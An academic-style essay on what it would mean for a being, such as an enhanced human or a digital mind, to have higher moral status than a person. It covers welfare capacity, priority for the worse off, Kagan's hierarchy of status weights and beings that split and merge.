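# What it would mean for a being to have higher moral status than a person

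## Moral status, persons and the four things "higher" could mean

A being has higher moral status than a person if others owe it more than they owe a person, simply because of what it is. The usual candidates are radically enhanced humans, gods and artificial minds. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two drowning swimmers, an ordinary woman and a being that everyone tells the rescuer has higher moral status than she does. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, discuss a similar rescue involving a human and a cognitively superior "post-human", and conclude that a rescuer who knew the post-human had the higher status would have to save it, other things being equal.

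That conclusion is ambiguous. The rescuer might think that the loss of the second swimmer's life counts for more than an equal loss to the woman, or that the second swimmer has a stronger right to her help. Neither view implies that the rescuer may hold the woman underwater so the second swimmer can use her as a float, or that the rescuer must obey the second swimmer if it tells her to save the woman first. The rescuer may also have reasons to save the second swimmer that are unrelated to its moral status, such as that it would live another thousand years or is the only surgeon in port.

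The question in its present form came out of bioethics. Allen Buchanan (2009), in *Moral status and Human Enhancement*, asked whether improving people's minds could also raise their moral status, and doubted that there was any status above a person's. David DeGrazia took up the question in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, and Thomas Douglas (2012) replied to him there in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*. Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, argued that beings of higher status are possible and that people should not risk creating them. These authors were writing about enhanced humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, turned to conscious software. They distinguished a "super-patient", a being with superhuman moral status, from a "super-beneficiary", which is merely far better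 than humans at turning resources into well-being. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, added artificial minds that are very unlike humans but neither above nor below them in the properties that matter. Schwitzgebel's *Strange Intelligence*, a draft of June 2026, takes this further with AI persons whose rights equal a human's but who can divide and merge at will, so that there is no stable number of them.

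### Status, standing and persons

On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, something has moral status just in case it counts morally for its own sake, at least a little, or its interests do. Others can then wrong it. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, gives the example of a rock. Someone who destroys it may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the rock. A being's status therefore concerns what others owe it for its own sake, because of what it is, and not what they owe it because it is useful to them or is their child.

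On DeGrazia's definition, which Clarke and Savulescu quote, X has moral status when moral agents have obligations regarding X, X has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. We could speak of obligations and interests without mentioning status, but DeGrazia keeps the term as convenient shorthand. Clarke and Savulescu mention another reason to keep it, which is that it links what others owe a being to the non-moral facts about it, such as a capacity to reason, that explain why they owe it. If that is right, anyone who claims a higher status for some being must say both how it should be treated and which facts about it explain why. Some philosophers would rather drop the vocabulary altogether. Clarke and Savulescu cite Benjamin Sachs, who finds it obfuscating, and Oscar Horta, who thinks it can distort judgments about particular cases. Their worry is a fair one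 about the word "higher" in particular.

Philosophers also use the related term "moral standing" in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it typically means the same as "moral status", and Schwitzgebel uses it that way in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. For Buchanan, whose definitions Agar quotes, a being has standing if it counts morally in its own right, while status is comparative, so one being with standing may count for more than another. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan (2021) imagines "unconnected individuals", creatures that feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires or expectations. He thinks nothing would be lost if an exact duplicate replaced one of them, so the creature does not matter in itself. But its pain still matters, and there is reason to stop it for the creature's own sake. McMahan therefore gives such creatures standing without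 status. Schwitzgebel's title is puzzling under either Buchanan's or McMahan's definition, since neither treats standing as something a being could have a superhuman amount of, so "status" is the safer word for whatever comes in levels.

A *person* is a being with self-consciousness and enough rationality to act on reasons and answer for its acts. This definition combines two traditions that Agar keeps apart. In the Kantian tradition, persons can hold one another to account, and in the Lockean tradition, they are rational, self-conscious and aware of having interests that last over time. Neither requires a person to be human, so an ape or a machine might qualify, and a newborn human might not. Clarke and Savulescu list several rival proposals for what gives adult humans their status (the ability to will, planning for the future, self-awareness, the capacity to care) and remark that making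 personhood the test only replaces one hard question with another. This is less of a problem when comparing persons with a supposedly superior being, because an ordinary adult qualifies under all of these proposals.

Buchanan calls a being a *mere person* if it meets the conditions for personhood but no condition for a higher status. McMahan calls a being above that level a *supra-person*, while many others, including Agar, write "post-person". Agar notes that a supra-person would still be a person, though not a mere person.

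Philosophers usually ascribe one equal status to all ordinary adult humans and call it *full moral status*. The word "full" is a little misleading. Schwitzgebel compares it to a gas gauge that tops out at "full" when it reaches humans, and Clarke and Savulescu point out that the phrase suggests a maximum without giving any reason to believe there is one.

A better reason to expect a ceiling is the *threshold view*, on which everyone who has enough of the relevant capacity has equal status, however far above the threshold they are. Adults differ a good deal in how well they reason, yet hardly anyone thinks the better reasoners matter more, and a threshold explains why they don't. But Agar, borrowing a distinction from Douglas, points out that a "weak" threshold would explain this too. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference to status, but very large ones still might.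 Similarly, a language school might put students of somewhat different ability into one intermediate class and also run an advanced one. If all human variation above the threshold is moderate in this sense, human equality is consistent with both kinds of threshold and can't be used to decide which is correct.

### Four meanings of "higher"

Let S be a supra-person and P a mere person. Someone who says that S has higher moral status than P could mean any of four things.

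1. A gain or loss to S counts for more than an equal gain or loss to P. Both have the same headache, there is one tablet, and S should get it.
2. S has stronger rights than P, or has rights that P lacks altogether. In a flood, people may break into P's shed for sandbags once three houses are in danger, but into S's shed only once thirty are.
3. S has greater protection from sacrifice, so that harming S as a means to helping others is wrong in cases where harming P would be permissible. It might be permissible to kill P to save a thousand people, and wrong to kill S to save the same thousand.
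4. P owes S deference because of what S is. When S tells P to give up her seat, she has a duty to stand that she would not have had if another mere person had told her.

Published definitions tend to merge several of these meanings. Ouyang writes that a being with higher status typically has "more or stronger relevant rights and/or" interests that carry greater weight, so the difference could lie in rights, in interests or in both. Agar explains a rise in status as a greater entitlement to some kinds of beneficial treatment and a lower eligibility for some kinds of harmful treatment. This covers rights and protection from sacrifice but leaves open whether S's headache matters more than P's. Shulman and Bostrom mention views on which status multiplies the importance of a being's interests, and others on which it brings a distinct set of duties. None of the three definitions includes deference,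 although it is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by rank.

Most intuitions about unequal status come from how humans treat animals, but these cases do little to distinguish the four meanings of "higher". Clarke and Savulescu observe that most people would divert a runaway trolley onto five sheep to save one human. That verdict could rest on the greater weight of human interests, on a right to life that sheep lack, or on how much more a human loses by dying. Social ranks are more helpful for distinguishing the meanings. Clarke and Savulescu illustrate hierarchy with the British peerage, in which an earl ranks above a viscount and a viscount above a baron. The baron may have to walk behind the earl in a procession, but no decent hospital would set the earl's broken leg first because of his rank. A title is not a moral status, but the example shows that someone can have precedence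 without their interests having extra weight.

### The matched comparison

To find out whether status makes a difference, we have to hold everything else equal. In a *matched comparison*, S and P are equal in number, have equal interests at stake, have the same ties to whoever must choose, and are equally deserving and equally useful to others. If the chooser still owes S more, the difference is due to status.

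The condition on interests matters most. DeGrazia's tentative view, which Douglas calls the Interests Model, is that all sentient beings have the same moral status and that some have a claim to more only because they have more or stronger interests. Someone who accepts it can agree that one should normally save a human before a dog, while denying that the human's status is any part of the reason. So a preference for saving S is not, by itself, evidence that S has higher status. On the remaining conditions, McMahan lists special relations between the agent and the victim, side effects on others and considerations of fair distribution as separate sources of reasons, and adds that someone's desert or liability can weaken or cancel the reason not to make him suffer. His mention of distribution suggests that S and P should also be equally well off overall, since otherwise a rule that favours the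 worse off will favour P.

Matching interests is hard because equal pain need not be an equal harm. McMahan observes that suffering always distracts a person and can shut out most of what makes her life good, whereas a creature with no capacity for agency has no such activity to lose. S might differ from P in the same way, if ten minutes of toothache made S miss an achievement that P could never have managed. The comparison therefore has to equalise the whole loss, which for death requires an artificial case. Suppose S and P will both die now unless they take a drug that would give either of them one more week, equally quiet and equally pleasant, and there is only one dose. Anyone who still insists that S must have it is making a claim about status, and anyone who would toss a coin is denying that S's interests weigh more.

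Sometimes an unmatched case will do, provided the mismatch runs the wrong way. McMahan suspects that most people think it less seriously wrong to kill a cow with ten contented years ahead of it than to kill a person, without her consent, who has only one less contented week to live. The cow has the stronger interest in living and the verdict still favours the person, so the size of the interest cannot be the explanation. (He finds the parallel claim about physical suffering much less intuitive.)

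The comparison also assumes that the chooser knows what S is. Clarke and Savulescu argue that a rescuer who is unsure whether a post-human has higher status should save it anyway. If it does have higher status, saving the human would be wrong, and if the two are equals, she may save either, so saving the post-human is permissible in both cases. The argument assumes that a rescuer may choose between equals as she likes. If fairness requires her to give equals an equal chance, a policy of always saving the post-human could wrong the human. Either way, saving the post-human as a precaution does not amount to judging that it has higher status.

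The case of one dose and two patients tests only for weight, so the other meanings need their own cases. To test for rights, we can ask whether the same emergency would justify overriding the same right of S and of P. To test for protection from sacrifice, we can ask whether one may kill S to save a group of strangers, and whether one may kill P to save the same group. A test for deference must use a case where S and P are equally well informed about the matter, since someone who obeys S only because S knows more is taking good advice rather than deferring to S's status.

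### Claims, permissions, powers and immunities

Talk of stronger or additional rights needs one more distinction, from law. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things. If Ann owns a bicycle, she has a *claim* that her neighbour not take it, which means that he has a duty to her to leave it alone. She has a *permission* to ride it (Hohfeld's word was "privilege"), which means only that she has no duty not to. She has a *power* to sell it or give it away, because she can decide to change who has which claims and permissions. And she has an *immunity*, because her neighbour cannot make the bicycle somebody else's by announcing that he has sold it.

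S might have more than P under any of these headings, and the consequences for P would differ. If S has an additional claim, P has an additional duty. If S has an additional permission, say to walk across land that P must go around, S is free of a duty that P still has, but P need not do anything for S. An additional power is more serious, because S could use it to create duties for P at will. If S has a claim to obedience, for example, P acquires a new duty whenever S gives an order.

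Hohfeld's fourth term, "immunity", means that others cannot change one's rights. Agar uses the word in roughly its ordinary sense, safety from harm, when he writes of the "reduced immunity" of mere persons in a society where others may sacrifice them. In Hohfeld's terms, Agar is discussing P's claim not to be killed for the benefit of others, and how much it takes to override that claim. If firefighters smash Ann's front door to reach a child in a burning flat, her claim that people keep out is overridden, but she owns the house as fully as before, and someone may owe her a new door. By contrast, a man of military age under a conscription law lacks an immunity because the state can change his rights by sending him a letter, although until it arrives his claim to be left in peace may be as strong as anybody's. Others might therefore be permitted to sacrifice a being in a disaster even if no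 one could ever cancel or alter its rights.

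## Why a greater capacity for welfare is not higher status

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined *utility monsters*, creatures that gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. He meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we ought to produce the greatest total well-being. If a biscuit would please the monster a thousand times as much as it would please a child, the total is higher when the monster eats it. The same reasoning applies to the child's dinner, her house and her life, and it implies that we should all end up "in the monster's maw", as Nozick puts it in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote.

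Utilitarians can usually answer the charge that their theory would give everything to one person by pointing out that people benefit less from each extra good. The tenth biscuit does less for someone than the first, so sharing tends to produce more pleasure than hoarding. Nozick imagines a creature to which this answer doesn't apply, because it keeps gaining more than others lose.

Utilitarianism counts a unit of the monster's pleasure exactly as much as a unit of the child's, so it does not treat the monster as mattering more than we do. The monster gets the biscuit because it would get more pleasure from it, and the child would get the biscuit on a day when she had more to gain.

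Shulman and Bostrom find the name "utility monster" pejorative and ambiguous. They suggest that Nozick's creature is closest to what they call a super-beneficiary, a being that gets far more well-being out of resources than a human can. His description doesn't imply that it is also a super-patient, a being whose interests count for more than equally strong human ones.

### How one being could benefit more than another

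Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. Three of them, cost of living, subjective speed and hedonic range, show that the term covers rather different beings.

A digital mind needs no house or dinner, and doesn't suffer from bad weather or old age. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy could then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life, even if none of the ten enjoys a month more than a human would. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, complains that their paper gives little argument and no source for the claim that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive, beyond the expectation that hardware prices will keep falling.

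Speed works differently, because a faster mind experiences more in the same period. Signals in a computer can switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than we do. Such a mind might live through a thousand years in one calendar year, and they argue that what it gains by living longer should be measured by the time it experiences. The same reasoning applies to pain. If S runs at a thousand times P's speed and both have toothache from noon until one o'clock, S experiences nearly six weeks of it, so it is fair for a dentist to see S first.

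Hedonic range is the most speculative of the three. Engineered minds could have pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary argument that human pleasure stops short of what is possible. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal improves its reproductive prospects nearly as much, so natural selection would have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A designer could make the best pleasures as strong as the worst pains, or stronger. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI system capable of a trillion times the greatest pleasure available to a human.

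Mathers doubts that the greatest possible pleasure varies between minds. Comparing the intensity of pleasures in different minds is a notoriously hard problem, and he thinks one of the best solutions implies that every conscious mind has the same maximum. A commenter on his post replied that one creature's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as its best pleasure and another's 40 times, in which case no common scale could equate both their best pleasures and their worst suffering. Mathers conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of his idea. The commenter also suggested copying a human brain and altering it step by step, with each change making its experiences more intense. That seems the better way to make sense of a superhuman pleasure, since one can at least ask whether each step was an increase.

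The three routes have different effects on a being's *capacity for welfare*, which is how well or badly its life can go for it. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, the first post in a series by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines this capacity as the range between a subject's best and worst possible welfare, and distinguishes welfare at a moment from welfare over a lifetime. A mind that is cheap to run may have the same capacity as a human, both at a moment and over a lifetime. A fast mind may fit more life into each year without feeling anything more intensely than a human does. Of the three, only a wider hedonic range raises how good a single moment can be.

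The "can" in the definition needs some limits. A pig in a crate has the capacity for a much better life than it will get, which is why its confinement is a tragedy. A god could give the pig a superhuman mind, but that possibility has no bearing on how to treat ordinary pigs. The post uses the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's distinction between capacity and potential to mark the difference. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece, since they could learn, but only a few have the capacity to play one now. Similarly, an unenhanced human may have the potential for an enhanced human's joys but lack the capacity for them.

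In the Rethink Priorities post, moral status is the degree to which a being's welfare matters. Many conversations supposedly about moral status are, according to the post, really about capacity for welfare. The two are easy to confuse because they seem to rise together in familiar cases. But a being could have a great capacity for welfare without high status, or the reverse. Schwitzgebel describes a planet-sized machine that undergoes the equivalent of 10<sup>30</sup> human orgasms every second but never reflects morally. On a view that ties status to rationality, this machine is not a person. The opposite case would be a serene god whose mood barely changes. Anyone who thought that gods have higher status than humans would be unlikely to change their mind on learning how little this god had to gain or lose.

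Some theories count capacity for welfare among the things that raise a being's status, but this is a further claim that needs its own argument. If S can feel more than P, we already have a reason to give S's larger feelings more attention. Defenders of these theories must explain why S's small feelings should also count for more than equally small feelings in P.

### One dose and two patients

In a hypothetical case, a clinic has one dose of a drug that would give P 10 units of welfare and S 1,000. This assumes we have solved the problem of measuring both patients' welfare on one scale. A doctor who weighs every unit equally and wants the dose to do the most good gives it to S.

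The next day S and P both have an infection, and each will lose 10 units of welfare unless the doctor treats it. Again there is only one dose. Now she has no reason to prefer either patient and may toss a coin. If S would lose 10 units and P 11, she should treat P. S's capacity for welfare is the same on both days, but on the first day S had more at stake. S's interests would weigh more than P's only if the doctor would be right to prefer S on the second day too.

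So a being's capacity for welfare is at most a clue to how much it stands to gain or lose. The Rethink Priorities post points out that an animal species might have a vast capacity for welfare but in practice live within a narrow band of it, so anyone choosing whom to help should compare likely gains and losses rather than capacities.

If S nearly always has more at stake than P, weighing their interests equally will nearly always favour S, and P may see little practical difference between this and S having higher status. Schwitzgebel allows that a being could deserve greater weight in practice while having the same formal status as us, and compares this to how utilitarians put humans before mice but grant both equal standing in principle.

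The difference shows when S wants something P already owns rather than a place in the queue. Suppose S would enjoy P's savings a hundred times as much as P would. A utilitarian may have to say that P should hand them over, but Shulman and Bostrom note that many other theories treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but not required, and forbid third parties to take them. On these theories, S's greater capacity for welfare gives it no right to P's savings. S may still have the better claim to state aid and scarce natural resources, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that P's share of these could shrink without anyone violating her rights.

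### Equal status and unequal treatment

DeGrazia's Interests Model is a general theory based on the distinction between stakes and status. On this model, all sentient beings have equal status, so if we ought to treat two of them differently, the reason must lie in their interests, capacities or circumstances.

DeGrazia tests this on two cases in which most people favour humans. In the first, four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat, and all five will drown unless one goes overboard. Nearly everyone would sacrifice the dog. DeGrazia thinks we can explain this by how much more a person loses in dying, without supposing that the dog has a lower status. In the second, rats carrying a dangerous disease have got into a house with two small children, and the parents can find no harmless way to remove them. Here the explanation is that the rats are a threat, though an innocent one.

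Differences in capacity can also matter without making anyone's interests larger. DeGrazia keeps his young daughter from drinking alcohol and drags his dog to the vet, both for their own good, and neither act raises a serious moral problem. Doing the same to a competent adult would, because an adult can make such decisions for herself. This important difference in how we should treat them separates adults from children as well as from dogs, but few people conclude that his daughter has a lower moral status than he does.

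DeGrazia opposes the Respect Model, which gives animals some moral status and persons a higher status that almost completely protects them from being used for the general good. He argues that anyone who accepts this model should also accept an even higher status for beings as superior to us as we are to animals. The Interests Model has no levels of status, so it can't rank us below such beings, which DeGrazia considers one of its advantages.

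Douglas replied that the advantage is smaller than it looks. One being may be owed more than another because its interests matter more, or because it has more interests or stronger ones. The Interests Model rules out only the first reason. DeGrazia imagines enhanced people who have exceptional memories, speak a dozen languages and have almost no weakness of will. They would probably have many more interests than we do, and some much stronger ones. They could then be owed substantially more while having the same status as us. Hospitals might rightly deny unenhanced people the most basic treatments to give enhanced people sophisticated ones, and equal status would be little comfort to the people denied treatment.

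Douglas considers the reply that higher status would make a bad situation worse, since the enhanced would then have larger interests that also counted for more. This may be true, but he sees a deeper problem. We would like enhanced beings not to outrank us because it would be bad for us if they did, and that is no evidence that they don't. DeGrazia himself says that a good theory of status should avoid resting on intuitions distorted by self-serving bias. By that standard, the comfort that the Interests Model offers to ordinary humans cannot count in its favour. (Douglas is otherwise sympathetic to the model.)

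The model may also leave unequal status in place. If we count a person's hunger and a dog's hunger equally, and then save the person because her life contains more valuable experiences, we seem to have moved the inequality from interests to lives. *Misadventures of Sentience*, an article on animals and the basis of equality, raises this worry and reports a stronger version from John Rossi, who thinks equal consideration of interests is incompatible with unequal status and that theorists of animal ethics should give up one or the other.

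Both approaches can indeed recommend saving the same swimmer, but only equal consideration requires the rescuer to be indifferent between the person and the dog when their stakes and circumstances are the same. It is uncertain whether differences in stakes and circumstances can explain all the priority we ought to give to persons. DeGrazia is inclined to think they can, but he calls the question wide open.

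### Priority for the worse off

Douglas's hospital is most alarming if only the total amount of good done matters. Many philosophers think that a benefit also matters more the worse off its recipient is, which limits what a super-beneficiary can claim. Derek Parfit named this position the Priority View.

In a simple version, the moral value of a being's welfare is the square root of that welfare. Raising P's welfare from 9 to 16 units raises its moral value from 3 to 4. Raising S's welfare from 400 to 441 units raises its moral value from 20 to 21. The two improvements count the same, although P gains 7 units and S gains 41. The same formula applies to both, and each unit of S's gain counts for less only because S is already doing so well.

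With the single dose, this narrows S's lead without reversing it. If P starts at 9 and would gain 10, the improvement is worth about 1.36. If S starts at 400 and would gain 1,000, it is worth about 17.4. S's advantage falls from 100:1 to roughly 13:1, but S still gets the dose, and would as long as its gain were more than about 56 units.

Priority makes more difference when the resource can be divided. Suppose there are 101 units, each unit produces 1 unit of welfare in P and 100 in S, and both start with nothing. Under the square-root rule, the best division is the one at which a little more of the resource would add as much value if given to S as to P. If S has *a* units and P has *b*, their values are 10√*a* and √*b*, and extra resource adds value at rates of 5/√*a* and 1/(2√*b*). These rates are equal when *a* is 100 times *b*, so S gets 100 units and P gets 1. A rule with stronger priority,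 such as one using the logarithm of welfare, gives P a larger share.

| Rule | Resource to S | Resource to P | S's welfare | P's welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greatest total welfare | 101 | 0 | 10,100 | 0 |
| Greatest sum of square roots | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Greatest sum of logarithms | 50.5 | 50.5 | 5,050 | 50.5 |
| Make the worst off as well off as possible | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

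Every rule in the table treats S and P as equals, in the sense that if they swapped their abilities to benefit, they would also swap their shares. Yet P's share ranges from nothing to almost everything under different rules. A person who fears being crowded out by super-beneficiaries therefore has as much reason to ask about priority for the worse off as about status.

Giving priority to the worse off is different from diminishing returns, where each extra unit of resources adds less to a person's welfare. In the example, S gains as much from its hundredth unit as from its first, and the square root still leaves something for P. Diminishing returns can help P in another way, by making a small share of a very large economy nearly as good for her as the whole. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if super-beneficiaries received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, humans might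 still be more than 90 per cent as satisfied as if they had everything, because digital minds would have made the economy so large. Mathers observes that they never spell out this argument. He also notes that Bostrom had earlier suggested future humans might find expensive new ways of living extremely well, in which case the other 99.99 per cent might add a lot to their welfare.

Priority does not always favour ordinary humans, either. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that are psychologically mature but chronologically young, whose owners delete them as soon as a newer model does the work more cheaply. A mind that has only a few weeks but could have lived for centuries may be very badly off. If S starts at 9 and P at 400, the same dose gives S an advantage of about 116 to 1, which is larger than its advantage when only the total counted.

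### Numbers, usefulness and loyalty

A large population can also be mistaken for higher status. The first route to super-beneficiaries on Shulman and Bostrom's list is reproductive capacity. Software is easy to copy, so digital minds could come to vastly outnumber humans, and their collective claims would grow with their numbers. Mathers objects that this confuses individual with collective outweighing. By Shulman and Bostrom's own definition, a super-beneficiary is a single being that is unusually good at turning resources into well-being. The existence of a billion digital minds would not be evidence that any one of them is good at this, or that the billion together get more well-being from each unit of resources than humans do. It would mean only that their total well-being might be larger. Mathers allows that Shulman and Bostrom may have just put the passage under the wrong heading, and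 their abstract does distinguish the collective benefits of mass-produced minds from the claims of exceptional individuals.

Insects could collectively outweigh humans without any insect outranking a human. There are about ten quintillion insects, more than a billion for each living human. If the average insect had even a billionth as much at stake as the average human, insects together would have more at stake than humanity. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), a critical review by Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, finds that three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems endorse principles that could lead to a radical demotion of human interests, though their authors play this down. Such principles could still rank every insect far below every human.

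The same distinction matters for public money. Shulman and Bostrom worry about a universal basic income in a world where digital minds reproduce quickly and have as good a claim to it as humans. If everyone gets the same payment, it could fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spends where the money sustains the most life, it will fund a year for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Mathers answers that treating people as equals doesn't require paying them equally. Many states give disabled people extra benefits, and hardly anyone thinks this unfair to others. The analogy works well if the fund can meet everyone's needs. If it can't, supporting each human may mean that a great many digital minds die, a problem that disability benefits have never posed.

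Usefulness is easier to distinguish from moral status. When covid-19 vaccines were scarce, many countries gave early doses to nurses, because a healthy nurse can look after other patients. A nurse who had retired the month before might have had to wait, but nobody thought that retiring had lowered her moral status. An artificial mind that designed vaccines could have an even stronger claim to protection for the same kind of reason, and it too would lose that claim if someone else took over the work. Usefulness might also protect humans from super-beneficiaries, because on the simple utilitarian view that Shulman and Bostrom describe, humanity should give up all its resources and perish only if it is no longer useful.

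Loyalty to our own kind can make us favour a human whose status is no higher than anyone else's. Bernard Williams defended such loyalty in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined powerful and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without human beings. He thought the right question to ask a human who agreed with them was "Which side are you on?" Williams was defending a preference that humans may have because they are human, and he did not claim that humans matter most from the point of view of the universe.

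Savulescu rejected this in a reply that asks what we would owe to enhanced beings and gods. He thinks that how we should treat a being depends on what it is like, and that its species is not in itself a reason to prefer it. Shulman and Bostrom leave more room for partiality. They point out that states already do much more for their own citizens than for foreigners who are poorer and no less deserving. But they also warn that people have used similar doctrines to justify oppressing other humans, and ask whether discrimination against digital minds would be like racial supremacy. If the justification is instead that we owe more to members of our own community, it may not favour humans, because a digital mind that has worked beside someone for years as an assistant is closer to her than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

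Unlike higher status, loyalty gives reasons that depend on one's relationship to the being in question. If S had higher status, everyone, including P's friends and strangers, would have a reason to give S's interests more weight. Loyalty gives a human a reason to favour P and gives S's own kind a reason to favour S. A human doctor might also admit that S has the higher status and still treat P first out of loyalty, much as a father might save his own daughter before two strangers without thinking that she matters more than they do.

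### A being that splits and merges

All these comparisons assume that we can tell how many beings there are. Schwitzgebel describes a case in which we may not be able to. On Monday an artificial mind, much like a human one, is a single individual. On Tuesday it divides into a thousand copies, which do various tasks. On Wednesday the copies merge into one individual who remembers everything they all did. On Thursday it divides again, but this time 200 of the copies leave to lead separate lives and never return.

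He calls this being a *fission-fusion monster*, and in *Strange Intelligence* he pairs it with Nozick's utility monster. Utility monsters are a problem for theories that maximise total utility, while fission-fusion monsters are a problem for theories of individual rights, which need stable, countable individuals to hold the rights.

Voting shows the difficulty. If each copy has a vote, the being can win an election by dividing just before it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could copy themselves, we might require anyone who did so to share her vote with the copies, and that a similar rule could apply to digital minds. This would stop the tactic, but Schwitzgebel points out that if a thousand copies wanted to stay separate, each would have only a thousandth of a vote and, if the rule covered welfare payments, a thousandth of an income. They could escape poverty by merging again,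 but that might be something like a death sentence for a copy with plans of its own.

The same problem arises if we weigh interests instead of counting votes. Suppose a fire traps one copy on Tuesday evening, with the merger due the next morning. If the copy is a person in its own right, it is about to lose its life, but if it is one part of a larger person, that person is about to lose the memory of one day. A rescuer who must choose between the copy and P has to decide which description is correct before she can work out how much is at stake, and there may be no fact about the copy that settles it.

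*Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* argues that the separateness of persons is at best a contingent fact about people on Earth. For some group minds, the number of persons might be indeterminate between two and twenty-three. Schwitzgebel imagines a massive entity with overlapping parts that does about as much thinking as several humans but is neither one unified mind nor a set of distinct ones. We might make a rough count and give it the consideration due to that many humans, or we might regard it as a single complex being whose interests deserve significantly more weight than one person's.

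Schwitzgebel is willing to call greater consideration for a being that splits and merges a type of "partly superhuman moral standing". That description fits less well if we give the being more consideration only because it may be more than one person. A group of ordinary humans can also have a stronger claim than one human, even though no member of the group has a higher status. And if the number of persons in the being really is indeterminate, a matched comparison with P is impossible, because nobody can make the two sides equal in number.

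## Heavier weight for equal interests

Suppose S and P have the same headache, which costs each of them 10 units of welfare. The simplest way for S's headache to matter more is for us to multiply:

moral importance = status weight × change in welfare

Suppose a person, P, has a moral weight of 1 and a being with higher moral status, S, has a weight of 10. If curing a headache would benefit each of them by 10 units, curing P's has an importance of 10 and curing S's has an importance of 100. S feels no more pain than P does, so S differs from a super-beneficiary, whose claim depends on having more to gain. The weight applies to all of S's gains and losses, whether minor or serious.

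Only the ratio between the weights matters. If we gave P a weight of 7 and S a weight of 70, every comparison between them would come out as before. At ten to one, a loss to S counts as much as the same loss to ten persons. Suppose a rescuer can either save S from losing a good year of life or save a group of ordinary people from each losing an equally good year. She should save S if the group has nine members, and the group if it has eleven. (This assumes that losses to separate people add up, which some philosophers deny.)

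### Kagan's hierarchy

Shelly Kagan developed the idea of unequal weights in his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), mainly for beings with lower status than persons. His overview of the book, *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, contrasts *unitarianism* with a *hierarchical* view. According to unitarianism, everything with moral standing has the same status, so similar harms count equally whoever suffers them. On a hierarchical view, animals count for less than people, and some animals count for less than others. DeGrazia's Interests Model is a unitarian theory. A unitarian need not be a utilitarian and could instead hold that mice have the same right not to be harmed as people.

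Kagan argues that moral status is hierarchical because the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and unless something special prevents it, we should expect a being with more of these features to count for more. This argument doesn't imply that persons have the highest possible status. Kagan accepts that there could be "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, and finds the possibility humbling but not unacceptable.

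As McMahan explains Kagan's view, status multiplies welfare, and the multiplier for persons is 1. If an animal has half a person's status, suffering of −10 makes the outcome worse by 10 when a person suffers it and by 5 when the animal does. Kagan calls the choice of 1 arbitrary. A being could still have a multiplier of 10, just as a currency can be worth more than the dollar when exchange rates are listed in dollars.

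McMahan dislikes Kagan's fractional weights because they suggest that our reason to relieve an animal's suffering is weaker than the badness of the suffering warrants. He proposes that Kagan instead give a weight of 1 to unconnected individuals, the creatures without memory or desires, and a weight of, say, 2 to persons, with most animals in between. This would be mere relabelling if the lowest weight on Kagan's scale were 0.5, since doubling every number would remove the fractions and keep the ratios the same. But if an insect had a weight of 0.001, scaling up to remove the fractions would put persons at 1,000. Setting persons at 2 would then add the claim that no creature's pain counts for less than half as much as the same pain in a person.

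If weights rose smoothly with psychological capacities, they would also differ between ordinary adults, since some of us have better memories than others. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. One of his answers is that these differences are too small to matter in practice. Ouyang objects that most people think adults really are equal, not just close enough to be treated as equals. Kagan's more ambitious answer is *practical realism*, the idea that moral rules should suit agents with the limited knowledge and motivation we actually have. We are bad at measuring minds, so he expects the best rules to have only a few levels of status, perhaps half a dozen, with all ordinary adults on one of them. He adds that we might need a few more levels if we met superior beings.

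Practical realism could be worse for superior beings than that suggests. Kagan allows that the best rules might give severely impaired humans a higher status than their capacities warrant if people couldn't bring themselves to treat those humans as no better than animals with similar minds. By the same reasoning, the best rules might give S little or no extra weight if human parents couldn't bring themselves to give up their children's medicine to S. S could fairly object to having its status depend on our weaknesses.

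Kagan also thinks that a being's status depends partly on the capacities it may develop and on those it could have had. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, applies this to his dog Fido. There are possible worlds in which gene therapy has turned dogs into persons, but they are so unlike ours that the possibility raises Fido's status very little. An unenhanced human among supra-persons might gain much more status from what she could have been. If she turned down an enhancement last year that all her neighbours accepted, she could easily have had S's capacities, and Kagan's theory should therefore rank her closer to S than it ranks a person who died before anyone invented the technology.

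### Adding instead of multiplying

McMahan considers another model, in which a being's status gives us a reason to relieve its suffering in addition to the reason given by how bad the suffering is. He compares a person's suffering of −90 with an unconnected individual's suffering of −100. If the person's status adds a reason with a fixed strength of 5, our reasons to help her total only 95, so we should help the unconnected individual. If her status instead multiplies the badness of her suffering by 2, her suffering counts as −180 and we should help her.

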